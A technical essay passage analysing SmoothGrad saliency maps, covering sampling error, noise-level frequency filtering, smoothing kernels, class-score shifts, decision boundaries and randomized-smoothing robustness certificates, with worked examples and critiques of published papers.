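The two methods need very different numbers of copies. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a number of copies proportional to (M/η)² · ln(d/δ) is enough for SmoothGrad to come within a distance η of its exact average with probability 1 − δ, where M is the greatest length of the gradient and d is the number of features. They treat each feature separately in their proof, which on its own would add another factor of d to the number of copies, but standard inequalities for vectors of limited length do give a bound of the stated form. For an error of M/10 with 95% probability on the 299-by-299 image, the expression comes to about 1,550, times a constant they don't specify.

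Their bound for C-LIME has the additional factor of d. A linear fit to 268,203 features also needs at least 268,204 copies for a unique solution, so for images the equality is only of theoretical interest.

They tested both methods on three small classification problems: simulated data with 2 features, Polish company bankruptcies with 15 and online shopping sessions with 11. Each model was a network with two hidden layers of 10 units. The average difference between the two explanations shrank as the number of copies grew, and they judged the methods equivalent at about 100 copies or more. The explanations converged faster with less noise. On the bankruptcy data, they converged more slowly for a model with 86% accuracy than for one with 96%.

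### How fast the averaged gradient can change

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the exact average can't change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. They give M/(2σ) as its maximum rate of change, but this constant is too small. For f(x) = M|x|, the averaged gradient changes at a rate of √(2/π) · M/σ, or about 0.80 · M/σ, at x = 0.

The slip is in a lemma that equates the integral of the absolute difference between two probability densities with the total variation distance, which is half that integral. With the missing factor of 2 restored, the proof gives M/σ. Using the exact distance between two Gaussians, instead of the proof's upper bound on it, lowers this to 0.80·M/σ. The example of M|x| shows that no smaller constant works for all functions.

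Their qualitative conclusion still holds, since more noise makes the average more stable and the constant doesn't depend on the number of features. For images, however, the guarantee is weak. Two averaged gradients can never differ by more than 2M, so the bound adds information only for inputs less than 2.5σ apart. With σ = 0.2, that is a distance of 0.5 across the whole image. If the difference is spread evenly over all 268,203 values, each value can change by only about 0.001, a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image.

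In their experiments, explanations changed little between an input and ten slightly altered neighbours, and SmoothGrad's stability levelled off at about 200 noisy copies. But in the two real data sets, the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the same as the features, so the noisy copies were spread about as widely as the data. Stability is unsurprising with that much averaging, and it doesn't show that the average resembles the original gradient.

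### Explanations as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend this view to eight explanation methods. Each one, they show, approximates the model with a simple function, and the methods differ in two choices: the neighbourhood and the measure of error. SmoothGrad uses Gaussian noise around x and looks for the single vector w that comes closest to the gradients there, by minimising

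(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(x + εᵢ) − w‖²

The mean of the gradients minimises this sum, so w equals the SmoothGrad map for the same copies, whatever their number. Measuring the error in the scores instead of the gradients gives C-LIME, which matches SmoothGrad only in the limit of infinitely many copies. As σ shrinks to zero, both give the plain gradient. Integrated Gradients also fits this scheme if the neighbourhood consists of scaled-down versions of the input.

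The best linear approximation can still be poor. At the lowest point of |x|, for example, the best slope is 0, which isn't the slope at any noisy copy. The minimum of the sum above is the total variance of the gradients, which is VarGrad added up over all features. Reporting this total alongside a SmoothGrad map would show how well one vector summarises the neighbourhood, and it needs no further passes through the network.

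Han and colleagues also show why taking absolute values doesn't fit the scheme. If a model is linear, a good approximation method should recover it, but taking absolute values gives a slope of 2 for f(x) = −2x.

They prove that an explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood is inaccurate in some other, and call this a no free lunch theorem. To prove it, they find the input where the approximation is worst and choose a neighbourhood that includes it. That input may be very far from x, so the theorem doesn't show that an explanation fails anywhere a user would care about. It does show that calling an explanation the best means little without specifying the neighbourhood.

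In their experiments, the type of alteration used in the evaluation also affected which methods did best. They applied each method to a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 country statistics, then altered the features it ranked as least important. Setting those features to zero favoured LIME, Integrated Gradients and other methods that scale or remove features. Adding Gaussian noise favoured SmoothGrad and plain gradients.

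SmoothGrad and plain gradients gave similar explanations in these experiments, but this is weak evidence that they agree in general. The networks for this task had test errors of 8.1 to 8.2 × 10⁻⁵, and ordinary linear regression reached 9.8 × 10⁻⁵. A nearly linear model would fit that well, and the two methods have to agree on such a model.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) is more sceptical about what anyone can learn from a local approximation. It argues that a single explanation gives no tangible information about how the model makes decisions unless the user knows that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. A SmoothGrad map gives the slope of f_σ at one input, but very different models can share that slope. For example, a signed average of 0 is compatible with both the V and a model that ignores the feature. The gradient variance distinguishes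 the two, which supports the paper's suggestion that explanations need to come with additional information.

### Two sources of error

A SmoothGrad map can differ from the original gradient ∇f(x) for two reasons. It uses finitely many copies, and it estimates the gradient of f_σ instead of f. Write SG for the map from n independent copies and V for the total variance of the gradients over the noise. Then

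E‖SG − ∇f(x)‖² = ‖∇f_σ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² + V/n

This result follows from splitting SG − ∇f(x) into the sampling error, SG − ∇f_σ(x), and the explanation gap, ∇f_σ(x) − ∇f(x). Squaring the sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because SG equals ∇f_σ(x) on average. This leaves the squared explanation gap as the first part of the result and the average squared sampling error as the second.

For the two-unit network at (1, 0.9) with σ = 0.1:

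| Copies | Squared gap | Sampling part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.46 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| unlimited | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |

From four copies on, the gap is the larger part, and going from 50 copies to infinitely many removes only 6% of the total.

Statisticians would call the gap a bias, and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* likewise describes Stein's form as unbiased for the smoothed gradient but biased for the original one. The bias counts as an error only if the target is the original gradient, ∇f(x), which a single backward pass gives exactly without SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad makes sense only for estimating the gradient of f_σ, and the only error in that estimate comes from sampling.

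### The Taylor series and its limits

*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, by Seo and colleagues, describes the average differently. If f is smooth enough, a Taylor series gives the gradient at each noisy copy in terms of derivatives at x. Averaging removes the terms with odd powers of the noise, because positive and negative noise cancel, and leaves

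E[∇f(x + ε)] = ∇f(x) + (σ²/2) Δ∇f(x) + (σ⁴/8) Δ²∇f(x) + …

where Δ adds up the second derivatives with respect to every feature. For f(x) = x³, the gradient is 3x² and the only correction is 3σ². At x = 2 with σ = 0.5, the average is 12.75 instead of 12.

SmoothGrad does smooth the gradient. Seo and colleagues conclude otherwise because none of these terms represents smoothing, but the series is another way of writing the Gaussian average, and the smoothing appears when the terms are added up. In the rippled score f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(50x), the fluctuating part of the derivative is 5·cos(50x). With σ = 0.02, the successive terms contain this part multiplied by 1, −0.5, 0.125, −0.021 and so on. These factors add up to 0.61, so the amplitude of the fluctuation shrinks from 5 to about 3.

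The series is of little use for ReLU networks. Inside a linear region, all second and higher derivatives of the score are zero, so the series reduces to the gradient at x. At (1, 0.9) with σ = 0.1, it gives (1, 5), but the true average is (1.48, 4.52). This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the score is smooth over a ball containing all the noisy copies. A ReLU network meets that assumption when no copy crosses a kink, and the average then equals the gradient at x.

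Seo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most modern networks are only piecewise smooth, and point out that networks can approximate any smooth function. But a close approximation of a function can have very different derivatives. For example, a ReLU network can approximate x² as closely as one likes with many short straight pieces, but its second derivative is 0 wherever it exists, while that of x² is 2.

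The smoothed version of a ReLU network does have second derivatives, which come from the kinks in the original network. *SmoothHess* (2023) calculates them from gradients at noisy copies of the input, using a formula related to Stein's form, to measure how features interact. With one feature, the formula is E[ε · f′(x + ε)]/σ². For f(x) = |x| at x = 0 with σ = 0.2, it gives about 4.0, although the second derivative of |x| itself is 0 on both sides of the kink.

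## What the noise level keeps and removes

Each noise level σ defines a different smoothed model. If we treat the original score as a sum of slow and fast waves, averaging over noise leaves the slow waves almost unchanged and nearly cancels the fast ones.

### Waves in the score and detail in the picture

A score of the form sin(kx) is a wave with angular frequency k, and it completes one cycle each time x changes by 2π/k. If k = 1,000, the score goes through about 159 cycles as a pixel goes from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Fourier analysis represents more complicated functions as combinations of many such waves. When the score depends on several features, each wave has a separate frequency for each feature.

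In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2024) analyse SmoothGrad in terms of frequency, by which they mean how quickly the score oscillates as the value of a pixel changes. They warn against confusing this with frequency in image processing, which usually means how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next.

A gradient map can have fine spatial detail even if the score doesn't oscillate as the input changes. Suppose a linear score adds up the pixels on the white squares of a chessboard pattern and subtracts those on the black squares. Its gradient map is a chessboard, however fine the pattern. SmoothGrad returns the same chessboard at every noise level, because it removes only detail that varies between noisy copies and doesn't blur the map across the picture. Mehrpanah and colleagues report from example maps that fine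 spatial detail and fast oscillation in the score often occur together, but this is a tendency of trained networks and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

### How differentiation and noise select a band

The derivative of sin(kx) is k·cos(kx), so a wave's largest contribution to the gradient is its height times k. A wave with height 0.01 and k = 1,000 contributes up to 10, as much as a wave with height 1 and k = 10.

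Averaging has the opposite effect. At a noisy copy, the cosine becomes cos(kx + kε), which equals cos(kx)·cos(kε) − sin(kx)·sin(kε). The second product averages to zero because positive and negative noise are equally likely. For Gaussian noise, the average of cos(kε) is exp(−k²σ²/2), so a wave of height 1 contributes at most

k · exp(−k²σ²/2)

to the averaged gradient:

| Angular frequency k | No noise | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 |
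|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.95 | 6.07 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 100 | 60.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In each column with noise, the largest contribution comes from the wave with k = 1/σ. The map therefore acts as a band-pass filter on the score, favouring a band of frequencies over slower and faster ones. Compared with the plain gradient, noise only weakens waves, and it weakens the fastest ones most.

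The score f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x) shows how much the noise level σ can matter. The sine term never changes the score by more than 0.01, but it contributes 10 of the gradient's 11 at x = 0. Averaging with σ = 0.002 reduces that contribution to 1.35, which gives an averaged gradient of 2.35. With σ = 0.01, the averaged gradient is 1.00, the slope of the underlying trend.

As with the slower ripple in the first section, the averaged gradient estimates the effect of large changes in x better than the raw gradient does, but the raw gradient is better for tiny changes. If x rises by 0.001, the score rises by 0.0094, close to the raw gradient's estimate of 0.011 and far from the averaged gradient's 0.001.

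These averages assume an unlimited number of noisy copies. At σ = 0.01, the individual gradients have a variance of 50, so averaging 50 copies leaves a typical sampling error of 1.0, as large as the trend. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take 5,000 copies. Some of the speckle in a SmoothGrad map may therefore be ripple that would cancel if more copies were averaged.

At the 10–20% noise that Smilkov and colleagues recommend, the filter removes even fairly slow waves. A wave that completes one cycle as a single pixel goes from black to white keeps 82% of its height at σ = 0.1 and 45% at σ = 0.2. A wave with four cycles keeps 4% at σ = 0.1 and practically nothing at σ = 0.2.

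Waves that involve many pixels disappear at lower noise levels, because the noise in all of them adds up. The score sin(5x₁) loses only 0.5% of its height at σ = 0.02. The score sin(5(x₁ + … + x₁₀₀₀₀)) has the same frequency in each pixel, but the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 2, and the wave vanishes. This score depends only on the total brightness, so a wave can involve no spatial detail and still vary too quickly with the input to remain after averaging. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe their analysis as treating one pixel at a time, and such an analysis doesn't show this effect.

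### Contradictory maps

SmoothGrad-Squared maps of the same photograph can highlight different pixels at different noise levels. Mehrpanah and colleagues show examples from ResNet-50, an image classifier, and explain them with the band-pass filter. They imagine two pixels that contribute equally to the prediction overall, but at different frequencies. The high-frequency pixel looks more important when there is little noise, but the low-frequency one does once there is enough.

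The noise level can change which feature the signed version of SmoothGrad ranks as more important. For the score x₁ + 0.01·sin(1000x₂) at (0, 0), the gradient without noise is (1, 10), so the second feature looks ten times as important as the first. With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.01, the average gradient is (1, 0.00), and the second feature disappears from the map. The ranking changes at a σ of about 0.0021.

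The noise level can also change a gradient's sign. For example, the score x − 0.01·sin(1000x) has a gradient of −9 at x = 0 without noise, but its average gradient there is 1 with noise of σ = 0.01. Mehrpanah and colleagues compare SmoothGrad maps of ResNet-50 at three noise levels and mark the pixels whose sign changes from one level to another.

SmoothGrad maps made at different noise levels describe different smoothed models, so they contradict each other only when each is presented as the importance of the pixels, without its noise level. A user who tries several noise levels and keeps the most plausible-looking map will tend to confirm what they already believed about the classifier.

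### Squared gradients keep the ripple

Mehrpanah and colleagues claim that squared gradients pass through a similar filter. In the notation used here, their formula for SmoothGrad-Squared is

E[f′(x + ε)²] ∝ ∫ k² · S(k) · exp(−2k²σ²) dk

where S(k) is the power of the score at frequency k. If this were right, noise with σ = 0.01 would remove the ripple in x + 0.01·sin(1000x) from the squared average as well. A direct calculation at x = 0 gives a different result:

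| σ | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 121 |
| 0.002 | 2.35 | 53.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 51.0 |

The derivative is 1 + 10·cos(1000x). Its square is 1 + 20·cos(1000x) + 100·cos²(1000x), and averaging over the noise brings the middle term to zero. But a squared cosine is never negative and averages one half, so the last term averages 50. The total is 51, and the trend contributes only 1 of it. The average of absolute gradients, Captum's default, has the same problem and approaches about 6.4.

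The error is in the paper's appendix. SmoothGrad-Squared at x is the integral of (f′(z)·√p(z − x))² over all z, where p is the density of the noise. The appendix replaces the product of the gradient f′ and the bell curve √p with a convolution, which is a moving average of the gradient under the bell curve. Convolving two functions multiplies their spectra, which produces the supposed filter. Multiplying a ripple of frequency k by a bell curve only spreads its frequencies around k and doesn't remove the ripple.

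A simpler check leads to the same conclusion. Shifting a function sideways doesn't change its power spectrum, so the right side of the formula has the same value at every input, while the squared average varies with the input. If a score rises linearly from 0 to 5 between x = 0 and x = 1 and is flat elsewhere, then with little noise the squared average is close to 25 at x = 0.5 and close to 0 far from the slope. This objection rests on the calculations here, not on a published critique.

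SmoothGrad-Squared maps still change with the noise level, but now because more noise brings in gradients from further away. On the plateau of the same score, at x = 1.2, the squared average rises from 0.57 at σ = 0.1 to 6.3 at σ = 0.3, because more noisy copies land on the slope. A second feature with a constant slope of 1 has a squared average of 1 at both levels, so the ranking of the two features flips without any ripple.

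Mehrpanah and colleagues also have an argument for squared gradients that doesn't depend on the faulty formula. Gaussian noise is symmetric around the input, so if part of the score changes equally in both directions, its gradients cancel in the signed average. The V-shaped score |x| at x = 0, from the earlier comparison of averages, is the extreme case. Squaring recovers this sensitivity, but it also keeps every ripple, however little it changes the score.

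### Choosing one noise level or averaging over many

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose setting σ automatically, to the noise level at which their filter is most similar to the network's power spectrum. For Gaussian noise, this amounts to summing the SmoothGrad-Squared map over all pixels, multiplying the total by σ to the power 5/2, and picking the σ that gives the largest result.

This rule has the same error as the formula. For a linear score, the squared average is the same at every noise level, so the product grows without limit and the rule picks the largest σ available. The same happens with the rippled score. The ResNet-50 results do peak below the maximum σ, but they come from a different kind of noise, in which the image was given less weight as the noise grew. That may have helped produce the peak. The scale in that experiment also depends on an earlier choice, since σ = 1 marks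 a cutoff just before the classifier's uncertainty stops rising as expected. A fixed rule, whatever its justification, does stop users from picking a map because they like it.

Their second proposal, SpectralLens, averages SmoothGrad-Squared maps over noise levels σ drawn uniformly between 0 and the cutoff. Drawing a random σ for each copy is equivalent to using a single noise distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The user no longer chooses σ but still has to choose the range. The ripple remains because it is present in the maps being averaged.

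A companion map, ArgLens, records the noise level at which each pixel's squared average is largest. Mehrpanah and colleagues read a low value as a sign that the pixel matters mainly through fast oscillations and is less robust to noise. The plateau example suggests another reading, since a high value there means only that the steep part of the score is some distance from the input.

They tested these ideas with insertion and deletion scores. Insertion adds pixels to an empty image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and tracks how quickly the predicted probability rises. Deletion removes them in the same order and tracks how quickly it falls. Better maps should have higher insertion and lower deletion scores. The results for ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs were:

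| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.375 | 0.209 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, σ from their rule | 0.412 | 0.170 |

SpectralLens had the best deletion score, 0.149. Mehrpanah and colleagues report a similar pattern for ResNet-50.

The gap between the first two rows is weak evidence about squaring, because the signed maps were ranked by the negative of the gradient. If three pixels have averages of 3, −1 and 0.1, this order puts −1 first, then 0.1, and the most influential pixel last. The stated justification is a minus sign in the Fourier formula, but that sign cancels when one calculates the gradient of an actual wave. In photographs, neither sign reliably marks important pixels, so a fair comparison would rank the signed averages by absolute value. The table gives better support for the σ rule, since both rows with squared gradients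 use the same ranking method.

### How much the maps of trained networks change

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how strongly explanations depend on a method's settings. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs with regular GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 classifiers, and with robust versions of both whose training included images slightly altered to cause mistakes.

Changing σ from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.3 altered the regular networks' SmoothGrad maps much more than the robust networks' maps. The rank correlation between maps at different noise levels was 2.5 times as high for the robust GoogLeNet as for the regular one. This fits the frequency account if robust training removes fast waves, because smoothing then has fewer of them to remove and the choice of σ matters less. The robust networks' plain gradients also changed far less than the regular networks' when Bansal and colleagues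 added noise to the images.

In the photograph where the two versions of ResNet differed most, more noise made the regular network's map look noisier and the robust network's map look smoother. Sampling error could explain this, because more noise weakens the waves that the map should show but not the ripples left by averaging too few noisy copies.

The number of copies also mattered, although Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50. Bansal and colleagues fixed σ at 0.15 and compared maps from 50 and 800 copies. The average pixel differed more than five times as much for the regular ResNet as for the robust one, even though the regular network's maps looked stable to the eye. In the rippled example, the typical error falls from 1.0 with 50 copies to 0.25 with 800.

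Bansal and colleagues also compared the regular ResNet's SmoothGrad maps with the robust ResNet's plain gradients. The two networks behave quite differently, with ImageNet accuracies of 75.6% and 56.3%. Without averaging, the similarity between their maps was 0.239, where identical maps score 1. As the number of noisy copies rose to 800, the similarity increased to as much as 1.4 times that value. They conclude that smoothing can mislead users by making different classifiers look alike.

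That conclusion is plausible, though a similarity of about 0.33 is still low. Part of the increase may also come from the measure, since two smooth maps can resemble each other more than a smooth map resembles a speckled one, regardless of what they highlight. Comparing SmoothGrad maps with the robust network's gradients for unrelated photographs would show how much of the increase comes from smoothness alone. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) describe the general problem as a trade-off in which a smoother explanation is easier to interpret but less faithful, because it describes a surrogate for the network rather than the network itself.

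### A separate noise level for each pixel

AdaptGrad, the modified sampling scheme mentioned earlier, gives each pixel its own σ so that fewer noisy values fall outside the range of real inputs. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which σ is proportional to the pixel's distance from the nearer end of the range, and recommends dividing that distance by 2.24. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel gets σ = 0.22, a dark pixel at 0.1 gets 0.045, and a black or white pixel gets no noise.

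At most 2.5% of a pixel's noisy values then fall outside the range. For pixel values spread evenly over the range, Zhou and colleagues calculate an average of 1.4%, compared with 16% for SmoothGrad with 20% noise. They call this share the map's "inherent noise", which is misleading because it describes the noisy copies rather than the speckle in the finished map. The lower share follows directly from how they set σ, so it isn't evidence that the map is more accurate.

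The frequency account reveals a drawback of this design. A wave with k = 20 keeps 67% of its height in the dark pixel and almost none in the mid-grey one. Even if the score responds to both pixels in the same way, one may stand out in the map because of its brightness. In the rippled score, x = 0 would be the lowest possible value, so AdaptGrad would add no noise and return the raw gradient of 11. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a version of this trade-off, noting that a smaller σ leaves more of the original noise in the gradient.

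For a given image, an AdaptGrad map is the gradient of a smoothed model, with the noise levels fixed at that image's values. A slightly brighter image has different noise levels and therefore a different smoothed model, so the maps of nearby images are not gradients of one function. For f(x) = x² at x = 0.4, AdaptGrad gives a slope of 0.80, but if the noise level changes with x, the average score around x rises at a rate of 0.96.

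### Noise of other shapes

The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian. In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared five smoothing kernels, the curves that set how much weight each amount of noise gets: a Gaussian, a uniform kernel, and three they call Poisson (better known as the Cauchy distribution), hyperbolic and sigmoid.

Every kernel with a probability density suppresses waves that are fast enough, but a uniform kernel can also turn some waves upside down, while a Gaussian shrinks each wave without reversing it. For the rippled score at x = 0, noise spread evenly between −0.0045 and 0.0045 gives an averaged gradient of −1.17, while Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gives 1.34. The uniform average depends only on the scores at the two ends of the interval, and the ripple makes the score lower at the right end than at the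 left. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour describe the same effect in Integrated Gradients, which averages evenly along a line.

The Cauchy kernel occasionally produces extreme values. If 90% of its noise falls within a distance r of zero, about 1% falls more than 10r away. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is roughly 1,500 values per noisy copy. Gaussian noise practically never produces values this extreme.

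The hyperbolic and sigmoid kernels are the same curve at different widths, because tanh(x) is a rescaled sigmoid. Any difference between their scores must therefore come from width or chance, and it gives a sense of how seriously to take small differences in the results. The comparison also measured localisation, as the share of a map's five brightest points that fall inside a box around the object:

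| Method | VGG16 | MobileNet | Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.709 | 0.572 | 0.761 |
| Gaussian | 0.699 | 0.664 | 0.749 |
| Cauchy | 0.712 | 0.552 | 0.760 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.701 | 0.636 | 0.738 |
| Sigmoid | 0.698 | 0.632 | 0.745 |
| Uniform | 0.692 | 0.636 | 0.751 |

Most differences between kernels are about as small as those between the hyperbolic and sigmoid rows, but the Cauchy kernel does much worse than the Gaussian on MobileNet. Gaussian smoothing improves on the plain gradient only for MobileNet. The paper's summary gives Gaussian SmoothGrad an average score of 0.704. The plain gradient averages 0.681 across all three networks, but the summary lists it as 0.641, which matches an average that leaves out Inception and makes the benefit of smoothing look larger.

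The noise level made even less difference to this measure. On VGG16, localisation stayed between 0.694 and 0.699 as the noise rose from 10% to 30% of the input range. Such averages can stay stable while individual maps change a lot, because the five brightest points may move within the object's box without changing the score. Bansal and colleagues likewise found that accuracy scores averaged over a data set didn't show how much individual explanations depended on their settings.

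## What the averaged gradient says about the decision boundary

Averaging over noise gives every class a new score, so the smoothed model has its own decision boundary, which may differ from the original one. A SmoothGrad map is also usually computed from the score of one class, but the boundary between two classes depends on the difference between their scores, with or without noise.

### Shifts common to all scores

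Adding the same function g(x) to every class score changes neither the softmax probabilities nor any prediction, but it changes the gradient of each score by ∇g(x), which can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that single scores and their gradients are "meaningless on their own", and they list SmoothGrad among the methods that use them.

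In the two-unit network, class A's score has the gradient (1, 5) at (1, 0.9), and class B's score, x₁ + x₂, has the gradient (1, 1). The margin, A's score minus B's, therefore has the gradient (0, 4). Adding 4x₁ − 5x₂ to both scores leaves the margin unchanged but changes A's gradient to (5, 0). A map of A's score then shows only the first feature, which has no effect on the margin at that point. Averaging over noise doesn't fix this, because the added function is linear and so adds the same gradient at every input. With σ = 0.1, the SmoothGrad map of A's score changes from (1.48, 4.52) to (5.48, −0.48).

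*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem by altering VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, without changing its output probabilities. Heatmaps computed at the last convolutional layer from the pre-softmax scores then highlighted the upper left corner whatever the image showed, while those computed from the probabilities stayed the same. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could produce models with equal outputs and very different score gradients, so the problem could in principle arise without tampering.

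Ordinary training probably keeps the shift small, though. The derivatives of the usual loss with respect to the scores add up to zero across classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the last layer's weights over all classes, and weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, shrinks it. If the average score over all classes starts close to zero, it then stays there, and a class score is roughly that class's lead over the average. (Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step separately, don't preserve the sum exactly.) But the prediction depends on the lead over the highest-scoring other class, and the average in ImageNet is taken over a thousand classes, most of them irrelevant to a given image.

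Srinivas and Fleuret ask why score gradients look structured if they could be arbitrary. They suggest that a class score also roughly measures how typical an image is of its class, so its gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical. To test this, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with an extra objective that strengthened this property. The gradients became more structured and more useful as explanations, but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. If they are right, a clean map for the gazelle class may partly show features the network has learned are typical of gazelles, including those that gazelles share with every competing class.

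### Averaging the gradient of the margin

The averaged gradient of the margin is A's SmoothGrad map minus B's, so any shift common to both maps cancels. At (1, 0.9) with σ = 0.1, the averaged gradient is (0.48, 3.52), with or without the added function.

With more than two classes, the user has to decide which rival's score to subtract. Suppose class A has a constant score of 1 and its two rivals have scores x and −x. At x = 0, the averaged gradient of A's lead is −1 over the first rival and 1 over the second. If the software picks the strongest rival separately for each noisy copy, the average is 0, because A's lead shrinks equally in both directions. The first two averages describe A's lead over a particular class, and the third describes its lead over whichever class comes second in each copy.

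None of these averages is necessarily normal to the original boundary. The averaged gradient of the margin is normal to the surface on which the smoothed margin has the same value as at x. That surface is the smoothed model's boundary only if the smoothed margin at x is zero. In the two-unit network, the nearest point on the original boundary is directly below both inputs in the following table, and the normal there is (0, 4). The table gives the angle between each averaged gradient and this normal.

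| Input | No noise | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.9) | (0, 4), 0° | (0.48, 3.52), 8° | (0.58, 2.81), 12° |
| (1.5, 1.6) | (2, 2), 45° | (1.52, 2.48), 32° | (1.11, 2.88), 21° |

At the input (1, 0.9), averaging makes the gradient a worse guide to the nearest boundary. This input lies in the same linear region as its nearest boundary point, so its plain gradient already has the right direction, and the noise mixes in another region's gradient. At (1.5, 1.6), averaging makes the gradient a better guide, because the nearest boundary point lies in a different region and the noise brings in gradients from that region. A user who doesn't know where the boundary is can't tell which case applies.

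### Averages of scores, probabilities and votes

"The smoothed classifier" can mean three things. The first averages the scores over the noisy copies and picks the class with the highest average, as SmoothGrad's smoothed model does. The second does the same with softmax probabilities. The third picks the class that the network predicts for the most copies.

The three can disagree. In both rows of this table, class A wins on 60% of the noisy copies and class B on 40%:

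| A's margin on the noisy copies | Average margin | Average probability of A | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 on 60%, −3 on 40% | −0.6 | 0.46 | 60% |
| +2 on 60%, −4 on 40% | −0.4 | 0.54 | 60% |

In the first row, A wins the vote, but B wins on scores and on probabilities. In the second, A also wins on probabilities. Multiplying all scores by a positive constant never changes the vote or the winner on average scores, but it can change the winner on average probabilities. Dividing the margins in the second row by 10 lowers A's average probability to 0.49. With very large scores, nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, so averaging them amounts to counting votes.

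For a linear classifier with two classes, all three methods give the original prediction, because the noise moves the margin up and down symmetrically.

The averaged gradients also differ, because scores give every copy's gradient the same weight and probabilities do not. With probabilities, the chain rule multiplies the gradient of the margin at each copy by P_A(1 − P_A), which is 0.25 for a copy on the boundary and 0.0066 for a copy with a margin of 5. The copy on the boundary therefore gets about 38 times as much weight. Saturation is a drawback for a single gradient, but in the average it gives more weight to copies where the decision is close.

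The share of votes for A depends only on where the boundary runs. Its exact gradient is

∇(vote share) = ∫ n(z) · p(z − x) dS(z)

where the integral runs over all points z on the boundary of A's region, n(z) is the normal of length 1 pointing into the region, and p is the density of the noise. This quantity really is an average of boundary normals, in which near parts of the boundary count more than distant ones. SmoothGrad can't estimate it, because the predicted class has jumps and backpropagation returns zero. Stein's form can, but hardly for images. On a 299-by-299 colour image with σ = 0.15 and 90% of the votes for A, the typical error is about 146 with 50 copies and 3.3 with 100,000, while the gradient itself can't be longer than 1.2.

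SmoothGrad maps of scores can therefore misrepresent which features decide the vote. Suppose A's margin over B is x₁·exp(10x₂). A wins whenever x₁ is positive, so the second feature never affects a vote. At (0.2, 0) with σ = 0.2, A gets 84% of the votes, and the averaged gradient of the margin is (7.4, 14.8). The map shows the second feature as twice as important as the first because the second strongly affects the size of the margin. This problem disappears when the margin is close to linear across the whole range of the noise, because the averaged gradient then points in the same direction as the gradient of the vote share.

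### Randomized smoothing and its guarantee

Classifying by vote has a use of its own. It protects against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered imperceptibly to cause a wrong prediction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an input can move before the winner of the vote could change. If the leading class has a vote share p_A and the runner-up p_B, the winner stays the same for every change shorter than

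R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p. With two classes, the formula reduces to R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). For a vote share of p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, R = 0.25 · 1.28 = 0.32.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that would still produce the observed votes. Moving the input also moves the cloud of noisy copies. A's share falls fastest if all the copies that vote for B lie on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of movement. For a share of 0.9, that boundary is 1.28σ, or 0.32, away from the input. After a move of 0.2 towards it, A still has 68% of the votes, and after 0.32 it has 50%. A's share can't fall faster for any other classifier with the same votes at x, so the radius is safe for all of them. No larger radius would be safe, because the actual classifier could be the worst one.

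The length of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value. A radius of 0.32 allows a change of 0.32 to a single value, or 0.0032 to each of 10,000 values. A change of 0.0032 is less than one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

Cohen and colleagues certified a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet photographs. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of photographs that the vote classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius at least that large. The second column is the accuracy on unaltered photographs.

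| σ | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0, 19% at radius 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

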